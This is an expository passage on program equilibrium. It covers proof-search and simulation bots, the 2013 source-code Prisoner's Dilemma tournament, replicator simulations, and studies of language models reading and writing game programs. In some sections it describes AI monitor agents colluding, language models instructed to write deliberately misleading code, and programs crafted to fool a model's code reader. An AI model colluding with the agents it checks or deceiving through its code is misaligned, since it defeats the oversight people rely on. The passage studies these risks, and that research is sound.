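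With shared random numbers, the two honest pirates see the same history and can hire lawyers together. Without them, pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one simulation. Each of the others then sees pirate 1 defect in every simulated round or in none, so simulating more rounds doesn't help. Each independently notices the defection with probability at most 3/4, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 gets 9 pieces in those cases and 13 on average in the rest, which comes to 10.75, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

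Cooper and colleagues prove that no other program can solve this problem if it uses its opponents' code only by running it, as long as the programs don't punish one another by never halting. Each program has a depth, the number of layers of simulation it starts, which may vary with its random numbers. A program can detect a deviation at a given depth only if its own depth is greater.

Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever it reaches depth t or more. It gains 4 gold pieces when it escapes punishment and loses 1 when both of the others hire lawyers. To make this unprofitable, pirate 2 must go deeper than t at least 3/4 of the time. But pirate 2 could then defect at those depths, and to deter that, pirate 1 would have to go deeper than t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time, which contradicts the choice of t.

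The problem doesn't arise in games where each player's move adds separately to everyone's payoff. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games that doesn't require shared randomness. They include the Prisoner's Dilemma and the game in which player 1 has to identify the culprit. In that game, a defector gains 5 points but loses 3 when player 1 punishes it and 3 more when the third player defects in return. Its expected payoff doesn't depend on whether the two punishments happen together, and defecting lowers that payoff if ε is less than 1/6.

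Simulating an opponent several times can also support cooperation that a single chain can't. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who then receives double, or $6. Player 2 can keep everything or return $4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4, and player 1 submits one that runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if the simulation returns the $4. Player 2 could do better with a program that keeps everything with probability 1/4, which raises its average payoff from $2 to $2.25.

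If player 1 instead runs player 2's program twice with independent random numbers and requires both runs to be fair, player 2 no longer gains by being greedy occasionally. The number of simulations stays at two, because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone. Researchers don't yet know which equilibria programs of this general kind can reach without shared randomness.

### Simulation against proof search

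One player might submit Grounded FairBot while the other independently submits a program that searches for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* proves that these two kinds of program can cooperate with each other.

When Grounded FairBot plays DUPOC, it certainly cooperates if DUPOC does, since it either returns C at random or copies DUPOC's C. If there is a proof that Grounded FairBot cooperates, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, so Grounded FairBot does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so both programs cooperate.

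CIMCIC needs even less. The statement it tries to prove, that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, follows directly from Grounded FairBot's code.

The original PrudentBot defects against Grounded FairBot because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and Grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The note therefore relaxes the test to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 when ε = 0.05. If θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects and gets 0.15 on average, while Grounded FairBot gets −0.05.

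When ε is at most 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε, any two of Grounded FairBot, DUPOC, CIMCIC and the relaxed PrudentBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is not in this group because it defects against every program whose text differs from its own.

The note treats random choices as an infinite string of bits that the program receives as input, so that Peano Arithmetic can be used to reason about them. If ε is 1/16, for example, Grounded FairBot returns C when the first four bits are all 0 and runs its opponent otherwise. A proof then only has to cover these two cases, and doesn't have to show that two Grounded FairBots halt with probability 1, which would be harder.

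The same treatment implies that Grounded FairBot cooperates with CUPOD, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. Some bit strings make Grounded FairBot return C, so no sound system can prove that it always returns D. CUPOD therefore cooperates, and Grounded FairBot copies it.

For simplicity, the note mostly ignores limits on the length of proofs. In practice, Grounded FairBot would usually have to run its opponent's proof search to the end before returning a move. This takes little time if DUPOC tries the short proof about Grounded FairBot first. If DUPOC instead tries every possible text in order, Grounded FairBot has to wait for that whole search, and a version with a step limit would reach the limit and defect.

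## Contests and simulated populations of readable programs

Researchers could prove how FairBot, DUPOC and Grounded FairBot would treat one another because they knew these programs in advance. Programmers who enter a contest against strangers have to guess which programs theirs will face. Alex Mennen held such a contest on LessWrong in 2013, a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries and their scores.

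### The 2013 tournament

Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a language in which a program can easily run another program's text. The function played a single round against each of the other 20 entries. Two cooperators got 2 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. A defector that met a cooperator got 3, and the cooperator got 0. Programs couldn't open files, so one that needed its own text had to be a quine. The winner received half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

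A program had 10 seconds to return C or D. If it ran out of time, crashed or returned anything else, its player scored as if the program had cooperated, and the opponent scored as if the program had defected. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain points by stalling or making an opponent stall.

Margaret Sy won with 39 points, ahead of rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Sy's program defected 80% of the time, and the other two defected half the time. The average score was 29. If all 21 programs had cooperated, each player would have scored 40 points, one more than Sy did.

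A single round per pairing left a lot to luck. Three entrants submitted programs that always cooperate, and these scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader of the results ran the whole tournament another 100 times, which took a day, and the three programs then averaged within 0.1 points of each other. The order at the top also changed:

| Entry | Official score | Average of 100 re-runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
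| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 | Cooperated with the three CooperateBots, defected against everyone else |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 | Copied its opponent after a strict test, and in practice defected |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 35.0 | Defected at random 80% of the time |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.4 | Ran its opponent and looked for imitators to exploit |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.5 | Chose at random, half and half |
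| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.0 | Chose at random, half and half |
| CooperateBot | 24 | 26.1 | Always cooperated |

The official result therefore overstates how well random play did. But the re-runs are no better evidence that conditional cooperation works, since the two programs with the highest averages almost never cooperated.

### How the entrants inspected their opponents

Most entrants who inspected their opponents did so by running them. The sample entry in the rules ran the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperated if the opponent did. The four longest programs also started a timer alongside the simulation, so that they could stop the simulation and still return a move.

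Five years before Oesterheld published the idea, several entrants discussed or wrote versions of a program they called MimicBot, which works like Grounded FairBot. Selbram's entry was a MimicBot that also tested whether the opponent could reproduce its own text properly. Selbram expected it to meet and cooperate with many other MimicBots, but no opponent met the program's conditions for cooperating.

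Other programs searched the text for particular words. The entry that finished last cooperated with selbram's program because that program contained the word "quine". The same entry would also have cooperated with DefectBot, because DefectBot contains none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread".

BloodyShrimp designed a program to exploit opponents that simulated it against altered copies of themselves. The program checked whether the opponent's source code changed length between one layer of simulation and the next, and defected if the length changed.

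The entrant nshepperd wrote a program related to PrudentBot that crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other programs. While explaining the bug, nshepperd noticed that an opponent might be able to redefine a basic instruction such as "if" in the program running it, perhaps forcing that program to cooperate.

### Why defection paid

The scores show how little these programs rewarded cooperation. In each game, a player scored 1 point, plus 2 if the opponent cooperated and minus 1 if the player did. CooperateBot averaged a total of 26.1 points over 20 games, so about 13 of its opponents cooperated with it. Selbram's program defected almost always and averaged 36.2, so about 8 cooperated with it.

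Cooperating with everyone therefore got about five more opponents to cooperate, which gained 10 points, but it lost 20 points, one in each game. It would have raised the score only if more than 10 opponents had responded. Even a program that inspected its opponents perfectly, cooperating with just those five and defecting against the rest, would have scored only about 5 points more than selbram's, assuming the five treated it as they treated CooperateBot.

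Quinn's program did well because it passed an easy test, which was to cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that checks only how its opponent treats CooperateBot would cooperate with Quinn's program and get 0 when Quinn's program defected. The official score of 33 for Quinn's program implies that it defected against five programs that cooperated with it.

Quinn's program waited 9 seconds before defecting. An opponent that ran it twice without a timer would exceed the 10-second limit and get 0, instead of the 1 point it would have got for defecting. Quinn got 1 point either way and said the wait was meant to lower the opponent's score. Under Mennen's rule, stalling an opponent earned no extra points, but the prize went to whoever ranked first, so lowering others' scores could still improve a player's rank. Program equilibrium doesn't cover this motive, because it assumes that each player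 cares only about its own payoff.

Random programs benefited because, as with Grounded FairBot, a simulated move may differ from the move in the real game. When a program copies one simulated move of an opponent that cooperates with 50% probability, each cooperates half the time and averages 1.5 points. This is less than they would get from mutual cooperation, but more than the 1 point that many of the elaborate programs got from each other.

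In the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, one reader cited Rice's theorem to argue that no analysis is guaranteed to reveal anything interesting about an opponent unless its programmer designed it to be analyzed. The reader suggested that programs should come with proofs about themselves, which the tournament software would check. Someone replied that the theorem is less of an obstacle than this suggests, because one can write a program that cooperates with everything that behaves like CooperateBot and defects against everything that behaves like DefectBot. The sample entry in the rules does this. The theorem only rules out a program that cooperates with everything that behaves like CooperateBot and with nothing else.

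The tournament is weak evidence about which methods are best. Few entrants knew Scheme well, and one of the people who submitted a CooperateBot said that more complex designs had taken too long to write. Nobody in the discussion described an entry that searched for proofs. The scores also depended on who happened to enter. One commenter proposed running the tournament over several generations, so that programs would have to succeed against other successful programs.

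### Eight programs and their meetings

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of this kind with a list of eight programs, some of which they transcribed from the 2013 tournament. The list contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, along with four programs that run their opponents against simple test programs:

- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the move. The sample entry in the tournament rules did the same.
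- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and returns the opposite move.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot returns D to any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot. It returns C to the others if they cooperate with at least one of two test programs, CooperateBot and a program that copies its opponent.

The table below shows the outcome of every meeting when DUPOC and CUPOD have the same large proof budget, with the row program's move listed first. The last column shows the row program's total payoff from all eight meetings, using the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and −1 from the earlier sections.

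| | Coop. | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | CC | CD | CC | CD | CC | CD | CC | CC | 7 |
| **DefectBot** | DC | DD | DD | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | 6 |
| **TitForTatBot** | CC | DD | CC | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC | 13 |
| **DBot** | DC | CD | CD | DD | CD | CD | CD* | CC | 0 |
| **OBot** | CC | DD | DC | DC | DD | DC | DD | DD | 11 |
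| **EBot** | DC | DD | CD | DC | CD | CC | CD* | CC | 7 |
| **DUPOC** | CC | DD | CC | DC* | DD | DC* | CC | DC | 15 |
| **CUPOD** | CC | DD | CC | CC | DD | CC | CD | DD | 7 |

The asterisks mark two meetings with unsettled outcomes, DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot. DBot and EBot cooperate with DUPOC because it defects against DefectBot, but DUPOC can prove that they cooperate only if its budget is large enough for a proof that its own search fails. The table shows the outcomes if no such proof fits. If one does, both meetings end in mutual cooperation.

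When all eight programs are equally common, DUPOC does best, with a total of 15. It gets 3 points from each of three opponents that cooperate even though DUPOC can't prove that they will. TitForTatBot comes second even though OBot exploits it.

### The equilibria

A player may also choose a program at random from the list, with fixed probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria of this game exactly. There are infinitely many, all mixtures of 21 corner points called extreme equilibria, which fall into three groups.

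| Group | Extreme equilibria | Probability that both cooperate | Payoff to each player | Programs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 | DUPOC, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot |

In every equilibrium with full cooperation, each player chooses DUPOC with probability at least 1/9, because CooperateBot and TitForTatBot are each vulnerable to some program on the list. Suppose a player chooses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t, and DUPOC otherwise. An opponent who cooperates with all three gets 2.

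If the opponent switches to DefectBot, it gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the others, for an average of 3c. This must not exceed 2, so c can be at most 2/3. If it switches to OBot, it gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DUPOC, so 2c + 3t must not exceed 2 either. Under both conditions, c + t is largest when c = 2/3 and t = 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for DUPOC.

So most players can use an exploitable program, as long as enough of the rest use DUPOC. The 1/9 figure depends on the payoffs and on which programs are on the list. Another unexploitable program that behaved like DUPOC could have the same effect.

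### Which programs survive

Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution, to see which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, programs meet at random, and a program becomes more common whenever its average payoff is above the population's average. The team ran the model from 1,000 random starting populations, each containing all eight programs.

Full cooperation emerged in all 1,000 runs. In 955 of them, the final population contained CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC. In 30 it contained only TitForTatBot and DUPOC, in 7 only CooperateBot and DUPOC, and in 8 only DUPOC. DUPOC's final share was never below 15%. Once the other programs have died out, the survivors always cooperate with each other, so each gets a payoff of 2 and none can displace the others.

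DefectBot did badly because other programs also exploit the programs it exploits. It gets points only from CooperateBot and DBot, and DBot gets so few points from every opponent that it soon becomes rare.

The model leaves out most of what decided the 2013 tournament. None of the eight programs randomises, runs out of time or contains a bug, and rank doesn't matter to any player. The model also allows DUPOC an exhaustive proof search that no computer could finish, so the model's result describes what the designs would do if someone could run them.

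Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with other lists. Removing CUPOD changed nothing important. Adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot, which cooperate with everyone except CUPOD and DUPOC respectively, reduced the share of runs that ended in full cooperation to 97.5%. DupocTrollBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so DefectBot gets 3 points from it while DUPOC gets 0. In 23 of the 1,000 runs, the population was still defecting at the end of a very long simulation. Once DUPOC is rare among DefectBots and OBots, it gains points only in its few meetings with other DUPOCs.

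With two more proof-searching programs on the list, including CIMCIC, every run again reached full cooperation. CIMCIC makes the same moves as DUPOC against the original eight programs, but DupocTrollBot doesn't recognise it and so cooperates with it. Having more than one design of cautious cooperator can therefore make cooperation less vulnerable to a program that targets one of them.

The two unsettled meetings affect these results slightly. If DUPOC can find the proofs it needs against DBot and EBot, it gets 2 from each of them instead of 3. Its total in the table falls from 15 to 13, the same as TitForTatBot's, and it spreads more slowly. The fully cooperative equilibria stay the same, and two more partially cooperative ones appear. Of 1,000 simulated populations, 959 then reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still defecting when the simulation stops.

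### When programs see only part of the code

Another experiment used the same eight programs, but instead of its opponent's full source code, each program received a probability for each of the eight programs the opponent might be. It works out what it would do against each candidate and cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, its caution level. With α = 0.8, for example, DUPOC cooperates if there is at least an 80% probability that its opponent is a program whose cooperation it can prove. DUPOC can now be exploited, because the actual opponent may be one of the other programs.

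Duclaux and colleagues compared two kinds of signal, both of which give the most probability to programs similar to the real opponent. The behavioural signal measures similarity by counting how many of the eight opponents two programs treat differently. The textual signal counts the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree, a diagram of its code's structure, into the other's, and divides by the size of the larger tree. DUPOC and CUPOD, for example, have trees of the same shape with C and D exchanged.

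To compare the signals fairly, the researchers measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's program that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a signal with transparency 0.5 supplies 1.5 bits on average. A signal with transparency 0 gives no information, which leaves the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, while one with transparency 1 identifies the opponent's program exactly.

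For each caution level, full cooperation became possible at a certain transparency and remained possible at every higher level:

| Caution level α | Transparency needed, behavioural signal | Transparency needed, textual signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above that level of transparency, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below it, nearly all ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where the behavioural signal made populations cycle among four programs, with both players cooperating about 20% of the time.

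The textual signal supports cooperation with less information than the behavioural one when programs are fairly trusting, but the behavioural signal needs less when they are more cautious. This can happen because two signals that remove the same amount of uncertainty can confuse different pairs of programs. Mistaking CooperateBot for TitForTatBot matters little, but mistaking either of them for DefectBot matters a lot.

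At α = 1, a program requires certainty, which only full transparency provides. Any less informative signal leaves some probability on all eight programs, including DefectBot.

These thresholds depend on the assumption about the unsettled meetings. If the missing proofs do fit within the budget, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. Duclaux and colleagues therefore don't claim a single threshold in that case. They also haven't proved that more transparency always helps in other games or with other lists. In theory it could hurt, because a program may behave differently when it receives different information.

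Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation here as a model of collusion between AI agents whose job is to check each other. On that reading, the finding is a reason to limit what such agents can learn about one another. They acknowledge that their eight programs are very different from large neural networks. In practice, an agent also wouldn't have a complete list of the programs it might face.

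### Language models as readers of code

None of these programs reads code as a programmer does, by looking through it and judging what it will do. Large language models can attempt this with almost any program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how often they judge correctly.

Their test uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library of Python programs. A model is given one strategy's code and must predict whether that strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to find the correct answers. They presented the code in three versions: the original, one with no comments and meaningless class names, and one in which a tool had also replaced every other programmer-chosen name with a random string.

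| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

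Scrambling the names lowered accuracy only a little, so the better models weren't simply recognising famous strategies by name. They may have recognised some by their structure, since many are well known. The models were significantly less accurate on programs that randomise. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may well score higher.

A reader that is right 88% of the time can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose it classifies cooperators and defectors equally well, and a player cooperates when, and only when, the reader predicts that the opponent will. With the payoffs used here, an opponent that cooperates gets 0.88 × 3 − 1 = 1.64 on average, and one that defects gets 0.12 × 3 = 0.36. The opponent does better by cooperating if the reader's accuracy is above two-thirds.

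This calculation assumes that opponents choose their programs without trying to fool the reader. That is true of the 239 strategies, but an opponent in a program game can look for a program that the model misclassifies. If it has access to the same model, it can test defectors until it finds one that the model classifies as a cooperator. By submitting that program, it gets 3 every time, whatever the model's average accuracy. DUPOC doesn't have this weakness, because a sound proof system contains no proof that a defector cooperates.

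The question in the test is also easier than the one a player faces. The library's strategies respond to an opponent's past moves and never read its code. A player needs to know how the opponent will respond to the player's own program, which may itself depend on the model's prediction about the opponent.

### Language models as players

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had two copies of a language model, Kimi K2, play each other by writing and revising programs over 10 stages. At each stage, each copy described a strategy in words and then wrote a Python program for it. The two programs received each other's source code and played 10 rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each copy could read the opponent's last program and see how the previous games had gone.

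The researchers used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. Players gain 1 point for each coin they take of their own colour. When a player takes a coin of the other colour, the other player loses 2 points, so a player cooperates by collecting only coins of their own colour.

The researchers instructed some copies of the model only to maximise their score. They instructed others to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and allowed a third type to deceive, for example by writing misleading code. They ran each pairing 10 times and used another model, GPT-4o, to classify how each new program responded to the opponent's last one.

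The cooperative type mostly wrote defences against tricks it had seen, and sometimes copied parts of the opponent's program. The deceptive type tried to exploit weaknesses more often than any other type, and was the only one that regularly wrote code mainly to mislead. One deceptive program in the Coin Game simulated each of its possible moves and the opponent's likely reply, then chose the move with the best result. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the revisions as independent of the opponent's previous program.

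The players allowed to deceive didn't score much higher than their opponents. All three types scored best against the cooperative type, which lost only a moderate number of points to the others.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced where each program used its opponent's source code and found that this use was highest at the first stage and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler as the model settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's earlier moves. Over 10 rounds, a program can get the information it needs from those moves. A single-round game has no earlier moves, so these results provide little evidence about whether language models would write good programs for it.

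The researchers then used the average scores in a replicator model, with the three types of instruction in place of individual programs. In the Coin Game, the players that simply maximised their score took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could end up with entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive players, depending on its starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The model compares only three types, so it can't show that no other program would do better against them.
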